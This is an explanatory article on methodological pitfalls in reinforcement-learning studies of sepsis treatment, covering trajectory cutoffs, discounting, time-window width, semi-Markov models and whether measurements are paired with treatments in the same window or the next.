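Discounting makes early endings more harmful, because a reward counts for more the sooner it arrives. With the AI Clinician's discount factor of 0.99, the reward of 100 for survival counts as 100 × 0.99⁵ = 95 after 5 steps but 100 × 0.99¹⁵ = 86 after 15 steps, although both patients are alive on day 90.

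A nine-point difference can offset a fair number of deaths. A treatment scores 86 if every patient survives and all stays end at step 15. It scores the same if 4.8% of the patients die but all stays end at step 5. For patients who are more likely to die than to survive, later endings score higher, because a late penalty counts for less than an early one. Most states have mortality well under 50%, so the score usually favours early endings.

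Komorowski chose a discount factor of 0.99 because he considered an early death and a late one about equally bad. Lower values would have given little weight to rewards 72 hours away, and the median stay was around three days. He also states in the thesis that the factor must be below 1 for the algorithm to converge. That isn't necessary when every trajectory eventually ends, and Choudhary and colleagues set the factor to 1 in ICU-Sepsis "to prioritize patient survival over treatment speed".

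Some preference for shorter stays is sensible, but many records end where the researchers cut them off, so a shorter record does not always mean a shorter stay. If many records stop in a certain state and most of those patients later survive, the algorithm treats that state as a quick route to survival. It will then favour treatments that lead there, even if the patients in that state were still on ventilators.

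### What the simulated stays looked like

Ji and colleagues found the problem while comparing individual patients with their roll-outs, a method they call trajectory inspection. They simulated five roll-outs for the man with the lung tumour. Two ended within 4 hours and another within 12, and he survived at least 90 days in all five. Two of the five roll-outs for the woman recovering from bypass surgery also ended within 4 hours. The average intensive-care stay they cite for comparison is 3.3 days.

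Two patients are too few to show a general pattern, so they then simulated stays for the whole dataset under the behaviour policy, starting from the same initial states as the real stays. The simulated lengths differ from the recorded ones, although they should be similar because both the transition model and the behaviour policy come from the training data. The recorded lengths have a roughly bell-shaped distribution, with a large share of stays cut off at the limit. The distribution of simulated lengths declines steadily from the start, as it would if each patient had much the same chance of leaving at every step, and short stays are more common than in the records.

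Ji and colleagues narrowed down the cause by comparing the model's average predicted probability of an ending at each step with the share of remaining trajectories that actually ended there. They used the states and actions doctors recorded at that step, so neither the learned policy nor earlier simulation errors could affect the result. At step 20, the cutoff rule ends every remaining trajectory. The model cannot reproduce this jump, and before step 20 it predicts too many endings.

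Ji and colleagues attribute only part of the drift to censoring. The bell shape suggests a possible cause of some of the rest. Few patients leave in the first hours after admission and more leave later, so the chance of a real discharge also depends on how long the patient has been there. A model that doesn't track time since admission averages over this too, so some of the real discharges from day three appear on day one in the simulation.

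Vasopressor use before the simulated discharges is also strange. Doctors normally wean patients off vasopressors and then watch them for a while before discharging them from intensive care. Ji and colleagues counted how often a stay ending in 90-day survival had a vasopressor in its last window. They called a dose large if it was in the upper half of non-zero doses.

| Stays that end in 90-day survival | Any vasopressor in last window | Large dose |
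|---|---|---|
| Recorded stays with discharge (8,271) | 4.9% | 2.6% |
| Recorded stays cut at the limit (1,714) | 10.3% | 5.6% |
| Roll-outs from test patients | 52.8% | 31.2% |

They offer two explanations. The 4-hour windows could account for some of the 4.9%, because the action records the highest dose in the window, and a patient who needed the drug for the first half-hour and was stable for the rest counts as having left on it. Censoring also adds patients who were still on the drug because they had not left, which fits the higher share of 10.3% among the cut stays.

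These explanations show how the model could contain transitions from vasopressors to discharge, but they don't account for a figure as high as 52.8%. The share of recorded stays on vasopressors is below 6%, however the two groups are combined. Much of the gap probably arises because the learned policy prescribes vasopressors far more often than doctors do. If a simulated stay can end from almost any state, and the drug is running about half the time, about half of the simulated patients will leave with it running. The comparison in the table therefore mixes the effect of the model with the effect of the policy. Counting vasopressors at discharge in roll-outs under the clinicians' policy would separate them.

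Ji and colleagues show that the model gets the timing wrong, but they did not retrain the policy without the rule, so they do not show how many of the model's 750 recommendations would change.

### Why the average length looked right

The AI Clinician's developers, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019), had tested the length of simulated stays in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, a reply to critics who had asked how well the transition model fitted the data. They simulated 2.5 million stays under the clinicians' policy, in 1,000 batches of 2,500, and ran each one until it reached an absorbing state. They called the results "very accurate". The simulated stays averaged 14.51 steps, compared with 14.42 for the real ones, and simulated mortality was 22.47%, compared with 22.5% in the data.

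Ji and colleagues remark in a footnote that the mismatch is harder to see in an average than in the full distribution. The averages agree almost automatically. In the one-state example, the average recorded length is 16.6, so the estimated chance of an ending is 1/16.6, and a simulation with that chance also has an average length of 16.6. The averages would match just as well if every ending were false.

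With many states, the argument is a matter of bookkeeping. Let v(s) be the average number of times a patient visits state *s*, and d(s) the share of patients who start there. Every visit is either a start or an arrival from some other window, so

v(s') = d(s') + Σ v(s) × P(s'|s)

where the sum runs over all states and P(s'|s) is the share of visits to *s* that led to *s'*. The recorded stays satisfy this equation because the probabilities are counts from those same stays. The simulated stays satisfy it too, because they follow those probabilities. As long as every trajectory ends, the equation has only one solution, so the average number of visits to each state must be the same in both, and therefore so must the average length. The same reasoning applies to the share of patients who die. Only chance and later changes to the table, such as removing rare actions, can cause a difference.

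The spread of the lengths would have revealed the problem. In the data, the standard deviation was 3.75 steps. The 0.23 given for the simulation seems to be the standard deviation of the averages of whole batches, since the corresponding figure for mortality, 0.86 percentage points, is about what chance alone would produce between batches of 2,500. Individual lengths vary √2,500 = 50 times as much as batch averages, so the simulated stays had a standard deviation of about 11.5 steps, three times that of the real ones. The simulation produced many very short stays and some very long ones, which happened to balance out in the average.

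The long simulated stays were possible because nothing stopped the simulation at step 20. If simulated patients had been subject to the same limit as real ones, the average in the one-state example would have fallen from 16.6 to 11.8, and the comparison would have failed.

The thesis's test of the Markov assumption has a similar flaw. If the chance of leaving a state doesn't depend on how long the patient has been in it, the times spent there should follow an exponential curve. Komorowski simulated these times from the transition model, fitted an exponential curve for each state, and took the close fit (a median r² of 0.97) as confirmation. But times simulated from a Markov model follow such a curve whether or not real patients' times do. *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care* (2021), which models when to send patients to a regular ward, repeats the test and gets an even closer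 fit. Testing the assumption would require measuring the times in patients' records.

The same bookkeeping helps explain why simulated stays in ICU-Sepsis are about four steps too short under the clinicians' policy. Censoring with terminal rewards doesn't change the average length, so the gap must have another cause. The filter for rare actions seems to explain little of it, since lowering the threshold from 20 to 5 raises the average only from 9.2 to 9.8 steps. The benchmark also replaces each disallowed action with a random choice among the allowed ones. This replacement makes the bookkeeping no longer hold and may account for part of the gap.

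Even the average length of stay can be wrong, either too short or too long, when a model simulates a policy other than the clinicians'. A model that discharges patients too soon under the clinicians' treatment can never discharge some of them under a learned policy. The 2022 paper *Superhuman performance on sepsis MIMIC-III data by distributional reinforcement learning* describes a sepsis simulator, built from estimated transition probabilities, in which the learning algorithm got caught in loops and some simulated stays never ended. The paper links the loops to the quality of the state representation.

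### Ways to handle the cut

The most direct remedy is to keep the whole stay. Every discharge and death in intensive care then appears in the data at its true time. But a 30-day stay has 180 windows, and most of the later ones have little to do with the first response to sepsis. A few very long stays would supply a large share of the transitions. Evaluation would also be harder, because the importance-sampling weight for such a stay would be a product of 180 ratios, and very few trajectories would keep any weight.

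An easier option is to treat a cut stay as unfinished. The database usually contains a twenty-first window, so researchers can record the patient's next state from it and then stop. In the one-state example, this leaves 332 real endings in about 16,600 steps, which gives the correct 2%. The trajectories of patients whose stays were cut no longer contain the reward, so the algorithm uses the estimated value of the state they moved to, which comes from other patients who passed through that state and did finish.

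That is a drawback, since those other patients may have been less ill. Suppose 10% of the patients who finish within 20 steps die, and 30% of those who stay longer do. True mortality is then 23%, but a one-state model that ignores the later outcomes estimates it at 10%. In the cohort that Sun and Tang used, patients who died had spent an average of 61.4 hours in intensive care, and survivors 45.7. Discarding the outcomes of long stays would therefore tend to remove deaths, so although it corrects the timing, it can make the treatment look safer than it was.

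Running the calculation for exactly 20 steps achieves both. The transition probabilities come only from real transitions, and a patient whose stay has not ended by step 20 is assigned the average 90-day outcome of recorded patients who were in the same state at the cut-off. Working backwards from step 20 then gives the best action for each state at each step. The final averages would be unreliable because the 1,714 survivors with cut stays in the data of Ji and colleagues average little more than two per state. They would also reflect what doctors did after the cut-off, which may not be what the learned policy would have done.

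Statisticians distinguish between a record ending and a patient dying. *Evaluating and Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes under Truncation by Death* (Park, Lu and Yang, 2025) gives each patient two markers at each decision, one for whether the record has stopped and one for whether the patient has died. If the record stops, survival at that point and everything later count as unobserved. If the patient dies, later measurements do not exist, and Park and colleagues object to treating them as missing.

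To account for patients who drop out, their method gives more weight to similar patients who remain. This requires that patients with the same recorded history have the same prospects whether or not they drop out, and that everyone has some chance of remaining. A limit of 20 steps violates the second condition after step 20, because no patient's record continues past that point. Weighting can therefore account for patients who leave the data at irregular times, such as those transferred to another hospital, but it cannot recover what happened after a cut-off that applies to everyone. With such a cut-off, researchers need either the later records or an outcome that occurs before it.

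If the state included elapsed time, the model could learn a different chance of an ending at each step, such as 2% at step 5 and 100% at step 20. The false endings would remain, but the model would no longer spread them to earlier steps. However, each state would have much less data. Using a separate set of 750 states for each of 20 steps would create 15,000 states, and the median number of visits per state would fall from 226 to about 11, before dividing them among 25 actions. Using three or four broad phases instead of 20 steps would need less data and still remove much of the spread.

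The starting point of a trajectory also matters. In the AI Clinician's data, a trajectory can begin 28 hours before the onset of sepsis, which researchers can identify only from the complete record. A doctor at the bedside therefore cannot tell that a patient is at step 3 of such a trajectory. Time since admission would work better because the doctor always knows it.

Finally, researchers can separate discharge from the 90-day outcome. At present, one absorbing state covers both a patient who walked out on day two and one who was unconscious at the cut-off and later recovered in a nursing home. *Optimal discharge of patients from intensive care* uses 400 health states and estimates the transition probabilities between them only from patients who were not discharged at that step. Discharge is modelled as a separate event, so these probabilities describe the course of the illness among patients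 who stay.

A sepsis model could do something similar, with separate endings for leaving intensive care alive, dying there and still being there when the record stops. A second model would then estimate the chance of surviving to day 90 from the patient's condition at that point. The ending for patients still in intensive care would need a clock or a fixed number of steps, because its effect would otherwise spread to earlier points in the stay, as happens with the current endings. The second model would also introduce errors, particularly for patients who left intensive care early and whose records contain little about what happened next.

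Setting the discount factor to 1 is easy and worth doing in any case. It removes the reward for ending early, but the early endings stay in the table.

### Whether newer pipelines keep the rule

ICU-Sepsis keeps the 20-step limit because Choudhary and colleagues took their patients and features from the AI Clinician's extraction code. They ended every trajectory in survival or death according to 90-day mortality, and their illustration of a simulated stay describes survival as discharge. An algorithm designer who downloads the tables would have no reason to suspect that some of these "discharged" patients were still in intensive care. With the discount factor at 1, the best policy at least gains no extra reward by ending a stay sooner, and its simulated stays average 11 steps, longer than under the clinicians' policy.

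The pipeline that Sun and Tang published in late 2025 uses a different version of the same rule, cutting stays at 80 hours. It gives +100 for survival "at discharge or at end of trajectory", and zero otherwise, so a patient on a ventilator at hour 80 gets the same reward as one who has gone home. Mortality in their cohort is 5.9%, compared with about 20% at 90 days in similar cohorts, so most later deaths apparently count as survival. This reward can therefore record the wrong outcome, whereas the AI Clinician's version only misplaces the outcome in time.

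The drift is probably weaker in their model. They summarize each patient's history with a recurrent neural network, which reads the windows in order and can in principle track how many have passed. They also evaluate their policies with a discount factor of 1. During training, however, they use 0.99 per step, and they compare steps of one, two, four and eight hours. Survival to hour 80 is worth 90 points with eight-hour steps, 82 with four-hour steps and only 45 with one-hour steps, so discounting favours early endings much more strongly when the steps are short.

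## How wide the time windows are

The width of a time window affects both discounting and how much detail the data keep. A chart contains readings and doses at irregular times, such as a lactate result at 2:40, a litre of fluid at 3:10 and a change of pump rate at 3:25. To turn these into equal steps, the AI Clinician's pipeline averages the measurements in each window, adds up the fluid and keeps the highest vasopressor dose. This discards the course of events within the window, which the doctor may have been responding to.

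Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure, the average over a heartbeat, is 75, 70, 52 and 71 mmHg at four hourly checks. The doctor sees the 52 and starts a vasopressor. If the four readings fall in one window and are averaged, the result is 67, slightly above the usual target of 65. In the prepared data, the patient then seems to have had acceptable blood pressure and received a vasopressor for no visible reason.

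Wide windows also hide how fast a dose was given. Half a litre of fluid given over 15 minutes to rescue a falling blood pressure looks the same as a slow drip of 125 mL an hour over four hours.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) examined such losses in 12,238 MIMIC-IV patients on insulin infusions. Insulin suits this because staff adjust it in response to blood glucose readings, so the record usually contains the reason for each change. The median delay was 14 minutes when staff raised the insulin rate after a high reading, and 8 minutes when they reduced or stopped it after a low one. A four-hour window is 17 times as long as the first delay and 30 times as long as the second. Averaging often hid dangerously high or low readings behind a normal mean, and windows often merged several dose changes into one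 action. Vasopressors act within minutes, so the problem is unlikely to be smaller in sepsis.

### How averaging creates confounding

Losing these readings biases the estimated effect of a treatment when the readings both influence doctors' decisions and predict the outcome. In the invented example below, all 1,000 windows have an average blood pressure of 67, but in 200 of them the pressure briefly fell to 52.

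| Pressure within the window | Deaths with vasopressor | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 2 of 40 (5%) | 38 of 760 (5%) |
| Fell to 52 | 36 of 180 (20%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
| All windows together | 38 of 220 (17%) | 43 of 780 (6%) |

The drug makes no difference to patients with steady pressure and helps those whose pressure fell. A model given only the average pressure can't distinguish these two groups, so it learns from the last row, where the drug seems to triple mortality.

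Schulam and Saria (2018), in *Discretizing Logged Interaction Data Biases Learning for Decision-Making*, make this argument in general form. Their starting point is the outcome model, which predicts the next measurement from all earlier measurements and actions:

P(Yₖ | Y₁, …, Yₖ₋₁, U₁, …, Uₖ₋₁)

Here Yₖ is the measurement at step *k* and Uₖ is the action. To predict what would happen under a different treatment, the model must include every variable that influenced both the choice of action and later measurements. A model given the full history meets this requirement if doctors based their decisions on that history. Averaging replaces the individual values and their times with one number per window. If doctors used the discarded details, the model lacks a confounder that the original record contained, so the data preparation itself creates the confounding.

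Schulam and Saria tested the argument on a simulated spring that moves with some randomness and that an action can push. They chose the true effect of the push, so they could check the estimates against it. Each position had a one-in-five chance of being visible, to imitate irregular measurement. The probability of a push depended on an average of the visible positions that gave recent ones more weight. The parameter β₁ set how strong this dependence was. At zero, pushes were independent of the visible positions. At negative values, low positions made a push more likely, much as low blood pressure makes treatment with a vasopressor more likely.

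They then averaged the visible positions over windows of 10, 20 or 25 steps and estimated the effect of a push, giving the model the correct values of all other parameters. With β₁ near zero, every width gave correct estimates. As β₁ became more negative, the estimates from wide windows became less accurate, and with windows of 20 and 25 steps one of the two estimated effects changed sign. A continuous-time model, which used each reading at its actual time, gave the same correct estimates as the original steps.

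A 20-step window contains about four visible readings, the same number as a four-hour window with hourly blood pressure readings. The simulation kept every push at its exact time, so the error came entirely from averaging the measurements, whereas sepsis pipelines also coarsen the doses.

The simulated decisions, however, depended on a single variable. In real records, a fall in blood pressure may also be reflected in urine output or heart rate, which would let the model recover some of the lost information. The spring simulation therefore shows that averaging can reverse an estimated effect, but not that it has done so in MIMIC. A simple precaution is to record the lowest and latest pressure in each window alongside the average. In the example above, the lowest pressure would separate the two groups completely.

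### What narrow windows cost

With one-hour windows, the fall to 52 would have its own row. But laboratories test blood only a few times a day, so in most rows the laboratory values would be filled in from earlier results. Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A value-based deep reinforcement learning model with human expertise*, tried windows of one, two, four, six and eight hours on MIMIC-III. The same records produced 138,116 training rows with eight-hour windows and 1,104,929 with one-hour windows. On a test set of 100 patients, narrower windows gave higher estimated returns and faster training. But they warn that one- and two-hour data have many missing values, which can lead to overtraining.

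Narrow windows also make evaluation harder. An 80-hour record has 10 steps with eight-hour windows and 80 with one-hour windows, and the importance-sampling weight is a product over all the steps. If a learned policy agrees with doctors at 90% of steps, it agrees at every step in 35% of the 10-step trajectories but only 0.02% of the 80-step ones. Agreement per step is probably higher when steps are short, because in most hours both the policy and the doctor leave the treatment unchanged, but this only partly offsets the loss of fully matching trajectories.

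Adams, Saria and Rosenblum (2020), in *The Impact of Time Series Length and Discretization on Longitudinal Causal Estimation*, measured both the bias of wide windows and the variance of narrow ones. They simulated groups of 1,000 patients with 257 time points each, then kept only every second point, every fourth and so on, until two points remained. From each version they estimated the average outcome if nobody were treated, using three methods: one weights patients as importance sampling does, one works backwards through time with regressions, much like fitted Q-evaluation, and one combines the two. For all three, bias made up most of the error when there were few points, and variance did when there were many. Variance rose most steeply for the weighting method.

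The bias in these simulations appeared even without confounding, because treatment given between two retained points had already changed the later one. When Adams and colleagues delayed the effect of treatment, the bias of the regression method stayed near zero as long as the window was no wider than the delay. They therefore recommend the widest window within which a change of treatment cannot yet affect the measurements. If antibiotics take at least six hours to show an effect, six-hour windows are acceptable. For vasopressors, even one-hour windows would be too wide.

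Adams and colleagues also compared one-, three- and six-hour windows in records of 9,523 sepsis patients from three Johns Hopkins hospitals. They estimated how waiting at least 13 hours for antibiotics, instead of receiving them within the first hour, affects the number of failing organ systems after 73 hours. An unadjusted comparison of the two groups showed almost no difference. All three methods that adjusted for confounding found more organ failure with delayed treatment, and the estimates were similar at every window width. This result is reassuring for a slow-acting drug but is weak evidence about faster-acting vasopressors. It also doesn't test Schulam and Saria's argument, because Adams and colleagues widened the windows by dropping time points instead of averaging over them.

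The best width also depends on how much data there is. *Managing Temporal Resolution in Continuous Value Estimation* (Zhang, Kirschner and colleagues, 2022) proves this for systems with linear dynamics and quadratic costs, where an intermediate step size minimises the total error for a given amount of data. *PhiBE* (2024) extends the trade-off to a much broader class of systems. Four hours therefore cannot be the right width for every hospital database. The task matters too. *Forecasting Patient Trajectories from the Electronic Health Records with Action-Conditioned World Models* (2026) predicted best with six-hour windows, compared with three, nine and twelve, and attributes the weaker three-hour result to sparse, noisy data.

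### Four widths on the same patients

Sun and Tang made the most careful comparison in sepsis, preparing the same 18,377 MIMIC-III stays with windows of one, two, four and eight hours. Before that, there was little evidence besides the side analysis by Wu and colleagues and a study by Lu and colleagues, in which one-hour steps changed the learned policy.

At each width, Sun and Tang used the same 38 variables, trained their recurrent network, estimated the clinicians' behaviour and learned a policy. They learned the policy with batch-constrained Q-learning, which ignores actions that clinicians were unlikely to take and so needs an estimate of their behaviour. One version used a fixed estimate from the most similar recorded windows (nearest neighbours), and the other trained a neural network to estimate the behaviour alongside the policy.

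The researchers scaled the fluid levels with the width of the window, so the highest level begins at 500 mL in a one-hour window and at 4,000 mL in an eight-hour window. A steady drip gets the same level at every width, but a rapid 500 mL infusion does not. If the patient gets no other fluid, the infusion falls into the highest of the five levels with one-hour windows, the second highest with two-hour windows, the middle one with four-hour windows and the lowest non-zero one with eight-hour windows. Some of the difference between the policies may therefore come from labelling the same treatment differently at different widths.

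Sun and Tang also tested every policy on data divided into windows of the other widths, because testing each policy only on its own width would have meant a different test for each. To test an eight-hour policy on one-hour data, they repeated its chosen action for eight steps. To test a one-hour policy on eight-hour data, they assumed that the action it chose for the first hour would continue for the other seven. They then added up the fluid, matched the total to an eight-hour level and took the highest vasopressor level. This assumption makes the test possible, but it removes the main advantage of a one-hour policy, which is that it can change the treatment every hour.

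The scores below are for the nearest-neighbour version and come from a form of weighted importance sampling. Survival counts as 100 points and death as 0, so the scores can be read as percentages of patients surviving. The clinicians' score is 94.09. The 95% confidence intervals are in parentheses, and the last column gives the range of effective sample sizes in each row.

| Test data | 1-hour policy | 2-hour policy | 4-hour policy | 8-hour policy | Effective sample size |
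|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 95.8 (93.5–97.9) | 96.3 (94.1–98.0) | 97.6 (94.0–99.4) | 93.3 (91.6–96.4) | 26–50 |
| 2 hours | 93.5 (91.1–95.8) | 95.2 (92.6–97.1) | 91.4 (85.9–95.9) | 91.8 (88.7–95.4) | 45–81 |
| 4 hours | 94.9 (92.7–96.9) | 94.9 (92.7–96.8) | 94.9 (92.5–96.7) | 94.4 (92.0–96.3) | 144–163 |
| 8 hours | 94.1 (92.2–95.7) | 94.1 (92.5–96.0) | 92.7 (90.7–94.8) | 94.1 (92.0–95.7) | 306–341 |

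Sun and Tang conclude that the one- and two-hour policies were the most stable and performed best overall. The point estimates tend to support this, but the evidence is weak because all four intervals overlap in every row of the table. Fifteen of the 16 intervals also include the clinicians' score, and the other misses it by 0.03 points. The highest score in the table belongs to a four-hour policy, which Sun and Tang discount because its effective sample size is only 26, from a test set of about 2,750 stays.

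Overlapping intervals don't prove that the policies are equally good. The four policies in each row were scored on the same patients, so an interval for the difference between two of them could be narrower than their separate intervals suggest. Reporting that interval would be the most useful addition to the study.

On four-hour data, the one- and two-hour policies have the same scores and effective sample sizes to two decimal places, so after the conversion they apparently recommend almost the same treatment. Nearly all the policies choose little fluid and no vasopressor most of the time, which leaves few decisions where they could differ.

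The neural-network version does not clearly favour narrow windows. On eight-hour data, its four-hour policy scored 97.1 (95.4–98.6), above the one-hour policy's 93.6 and the two-hour policy's 91.7. On one-hour data, the one-hour policy did well, scoring 95.7 (94.2–96.8) with an effective sample size of 160, the highest for that width. Sun and Tang acknowledge that the trend changes with the learning set-up. They also report fitted Q-evaluation estimates, but these are hard to use because some lie outside their own confidence intervals (one is 94.38, with an interval of 94.69–94.90).

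Other parts of the pipeline gave mixed results. The recurrent network's prediction error was lowest with one-hour windows (0.23, compared with 0.44 at eight hours), but predicting the next hour is easier, especially when many values are carried forward. The nearest-neighbour model distinguished between the clinicians' actions best with four-hour windows, with an AUROC, averaged over the actions, of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for one-hour windows.

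The choice of patients may also have worked against narrow windows. Sun and Tang excluded records shorter than one window, which left 18,995 stays with one-hour windows and 18,783 with eight-hour windows. To compare the same patients, they kept only stays present at all four widths, so every record had to last at least eight hours. That requirement should have left 18,783 stays, but the common cohort has 18,377, and Sun and Tang do not explain why the other 406 are missing.

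The common cohort has 618 fewer stays than the one-hour cohort, a reduction of about 3%. The missing stays include patients who died or recovered within a few hours, for whom hourly decisions should matter most. With only 1,089 deaths in the whole cohort, even 100 deaths among the missing stays would be a noticeable loss. Sun and Tang mention the possible selection bias but don't report how many of the excluded patients died.

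### Keeping the real intervals

A semi-Markov decision process avoids the choice of a width by letting each step last as long as it really did. If a doctor makes decision *k* at time tₖ and the next one at tₖ₊₁, the step has length Δt = tₖ₊₁ − tₖ. The model then estimates the probability of the next state and of the time until the next decision together:

P(s', Δt | s, a)

The value of an action becomes

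Q(s,a) = E[r + γ^Δt V(s')]

where E stands for the average over possible next states and durations, and *r* is the reward collected during the step, discounted to its start. With γ at 0.99 per hour, the value of the next state is multiplied by 0.997 after 20 minutes and by 0.94 after six hours. An ordinary Markov decision process would multiply by the same number in both cases. Discounting by elapsed time would also put Sun and Tang's four widths on an equal footing.

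In *Semi-Markov Offline Reinforcement Learning for Healthcare*, Fatemi, Wu and colleagues (2022) compared algorithms with and without this correction in a small grid game. Each decision moved the player one, two or four squares, depending on the player's position. Reaching the goal earned 10 points, and crossing one row lost the player a point, except at the row's far end. The standard algorithms counted every decision as one step of time, so they chose a route that seemed faster and lost the point. The semi-Markov versions found the best route.

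Fatemi and colleagues also studied warfarin, a blood thinner whose dose doctors adjust after a clotting test. Their 28,444 patients had visits between one day and three months apart. Weekly windows would have merged early visits only a day or two apart, while daily windows required inventing test results for the days between visits. A standard algorithm trained on daily windows mostly recommended leaving the dose alone, because nobody had changed it on most of the days in the data. The semi-Markov version recommended changes in proportions closer to the doctors' own. One-hour windows in sepsis could similarly lead a standard algorithm to recommend mostly leaving treatment unchanged.

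Fatemi and colleagues still had to fill in values that weren't measured, because their reward depended on how long the clotting test result stayed in its target range. They estimated this time by drawing straight lines between the results from successive visits. Sepsis studies mostly avoid this problem, since their usual reward is zero until the final outcome.

Few clinical studies have modelled the actual time between observations. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 healthcare studies from 2016 to 2026 that learned policies from past records, and 43 converted the data to regular intervals. Four hours was the most common width, and 16 of the 43 used it alone. Of the other seven studies, three had data that were already regular, three treated irregular visits as if they were equally spaced, and only one, on warfarin, modelled the actual intervals. Researchers use regular intervals largely for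 convenience, because standard algorithms are designed for equal time steps and the public sepsis code produces them.

One obstacle is that charts seldom record a decision to do nothing. They show a change in a pump rate, but usually not that a doctor looked at the monitor and decided to wait. If the data contain only changes, an algorithm cannot learn when to leave a treatment alone. Fixed windows solve this crudely by adding a decision to the data every four hours, whether or not anyone made one.

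*Insulin4RL* (Frost and Harris, 2026) takes a workable approach to insulin by treating every glucose measurement as a decision point, since that is when a clinician would most likely want advice. It compares the infusion rate 5 minutes before the measurement with the rate 30 minutes after, and labels the action "maintain" if the rate stayed the same. This gave 376,310 decisions from 12,209 MIMIC-IV patients. The semi-Markov model deals only with the timing of decisions, so to avoid averaging the measurements too, Frost and Harris give the network a list of up to 400 past events, each with its own time.

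They trained the same algorithms with a fixed discount per decision and with a discount per minute. The resulting policies differed, and one that used elapsed time scored best in fitted Q-evaluation. This score can't establish which policy would be better for patients. But in a simulated insulin trial, Frost and colleagues found that policies trained on the original intervals did better than those trained on four-hour windows.

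Sepsis has no single test that prompts most decisions, and monitors show blood pressure continuously. Researchers could create a decision point whenever the pressure falls below 65, a new lactate result arrives or someone changes a dose, and add one after a few hours without any of these. If the pressure fell to 52 and staff gave no new drug in the next half hour, that would then count as a decision to wait. The timing of decision points would still carry information about the patient, just as staff's choices about when to order tests do. The state would therefore need to include the time since the last decision. Otherwise, the model would treat a patient whom staff check every ten minutes like one they have left to sleep.

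## Whether a measurement comes before or after the treatment it is paired with

Most sepsis studies use fixed windows, so researchers must also decide which measurements to pair with which treatment. The obvious choice is same-window pairing, which takes both from the same window. For example, a row of data might combine the average blood pressure from 8:00 to 12:00 with the vasopressor dose over the same period. The algorithm treats the average as part of the state and the dose as the action that doctors chose in that state. But the doctors chose the dose before 12:00, when nobody could have known the average. If the dose took effect before noon, the average already includes part of its effect.

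Suppose a patient's mean arterial pressure is 50 mmHg from 8:00 to 10:00. A doctor starts a vasopressor at 10:00, and the pressure is 80 for the next two hours. The average over the four-hour window is 65, so the prepared data pair the vasopressor with a pressure of 65. But 65 is the usual target, and the doctor might not have started the drug if the pressure had been steady at that level.

The average also depends on when in the window the treatment starts. If the doctor had started the drug at 8:05, with the same immediate response, the average would have been 79; a start at 11:55 would have given 51. The same decision, made at the same low pressure, can therefore appear in the data as treatment of a normal or a dangerously low blood pressure.

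### How the treatment's effect gets lost

The vasopressor raised this patient's pressure from 50 to 80 mmHg. If the pressure stays at 80 in the next window, the recorded transition is from 65 to 80, so the model learns only half of the drug's effect. If the drug had been started at 8:05, the recorded transition would be from 79 to 80, and the drug would seem to do almost nothing.

The missing part of the effect appears one step too early. Suppose the pressure was already 50 in the previous window, when doctors gave a litre of fluid that didn't raise it. The data would show a litre of fluid followed by a rise from 50 to 65, which would make the vasopressor's effect look like the fluid's.

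Estimates of survival can go wrong in the same way. In an invented example, 1,000 patients start a window with a blood pressure of 50, and doctors toss a coin to decide who gets a vasopressor. Halfway through the window, the pressure rises to 80 in 400 of the 500 treated patients and in 100 of the 500 untreated ones. The death rate is 10% among patients whose pressure rises and 40% among the others, whether or not they received the drug.

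| Patients compared | Deaths with vasopressor | Deaths without |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure recovered (average 65) | 40 of 400 (10%) | 10 of 100 (10%) |
| Pressure stayed low (average 50) | 40 of 100 (40%) | 160 of 400 (40%) |
| All patients | 80 of 500 (16%) | 170 of 500 (34%) |

The last row gives the drug's true effect, which is to cut mortality by more than half. But same-window pairing sorts the patients by their average pressure before the algorithm compares treatments. The algorithm therefore learns from the first two rows, where the drug makes no difference. If the drug also had a side effect that killed another 2% of treated patients, it would look slightly harmful in both states, and the learned policy would withhold it.

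Statisticians call this adjusting for a post-treatment variable. It differs from confounding, which the coin toss rules out here. Even records from a perfect randomised trial would give the wrong answer if prepared this way.

The prepared data also give a wrong estimate of what doctors did. In the example, every patient had a pressure of 50 when the doctors decided, and half of them got the drug. According to the prepared data, doctors gave it to 80% of patients with a pressure of 65 and to only 20% of patients with a pressure of 50. Many algorithms keep the learned policy close to the estimated behaviour policy. Here, such a policy would treat patients with a steady pressure of 65, who may not need the drug, and often leave patients at 50 without it.

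These errors are largest when doctors start, stop or adjust a drug, which is also when a treatment policy would be most useful. If a patient gets the same dose for 24 hours, neighbouring windows contain the same action, so it hardly matters which one the researchers pair with a measurement.

### How common the error is

*Off by a beat* (Tang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) examined how often sepsis studies make this mistake and how it affects the learned policies. According to Emory University's release on the study, about 80% of the papers reviewed made the mistake, including the researchers' own. The resulting policies recommended too much or too little treatment in nearly half of patient states. In simulation, the policy learned from misaligned data left mortality unchanged, while the policy learned from corrected data lowered it by 8 to 10%.

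The simulation is the most informative of these results because it tests the policies on simulated patients instead of scoring them on the same flawed records. It suggests that the pairing alone can determine whether a learned policy helps. But the size of the benefit depends on the simulator, and real patients could respond quite differently.

A flaw in about 80% of the papers also weakens comparisons between algorithms. If two algorithms both learn from states that contain the effects of treatment, the one with the higher score may simply be better at using that information. The information would not be available at the bedside, where the algorithm would have to recommend a treatment before that treatment had any effect.

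### Moving the treatment by one window

Shifted pairing takes the measurements from one window and the treatment from the next. Sun and Tang, whose comparison of window widths shares an author with *Off by a beat*, use it and write it out as follows:

1. They divide the record at regular times tₖ = t₀ + kΔt, where t₀ is the start of the record and Δt is the width of a window.
2. Window *k* runs from tₖ up to, but not including, tₖ₊₁. The observation oₖ is everything measured in that window.
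3. A recurrent network summarizes all observations up to that point as the state, sₖ = f(o₀, …, oₖ).
4. The action aₖ is the treatment given in the next window, from tₖ₊₁ to tₖ₊₂.
5. The next state, sₖ₊₁, adds the observations from that same window, so it can reflect the effect of aₖ.

With same-window pairing, aₖ would be the treatment given between tₖ and tₖ₊₁. After the shift, all the measurements in the state come before tₖ₊₁ and all the treatment in the action comes after it, so the state can no longer contain the action's effect. The state can and should still contain the effects of earlier treatment, so the network also receives the earlier actions up to aₖ₋₁, the treatment given during window *k*. The network can then distinguish a patient whose blood pressure is 80 because of a vasopressor from one whose blood pressure is 80 without it.

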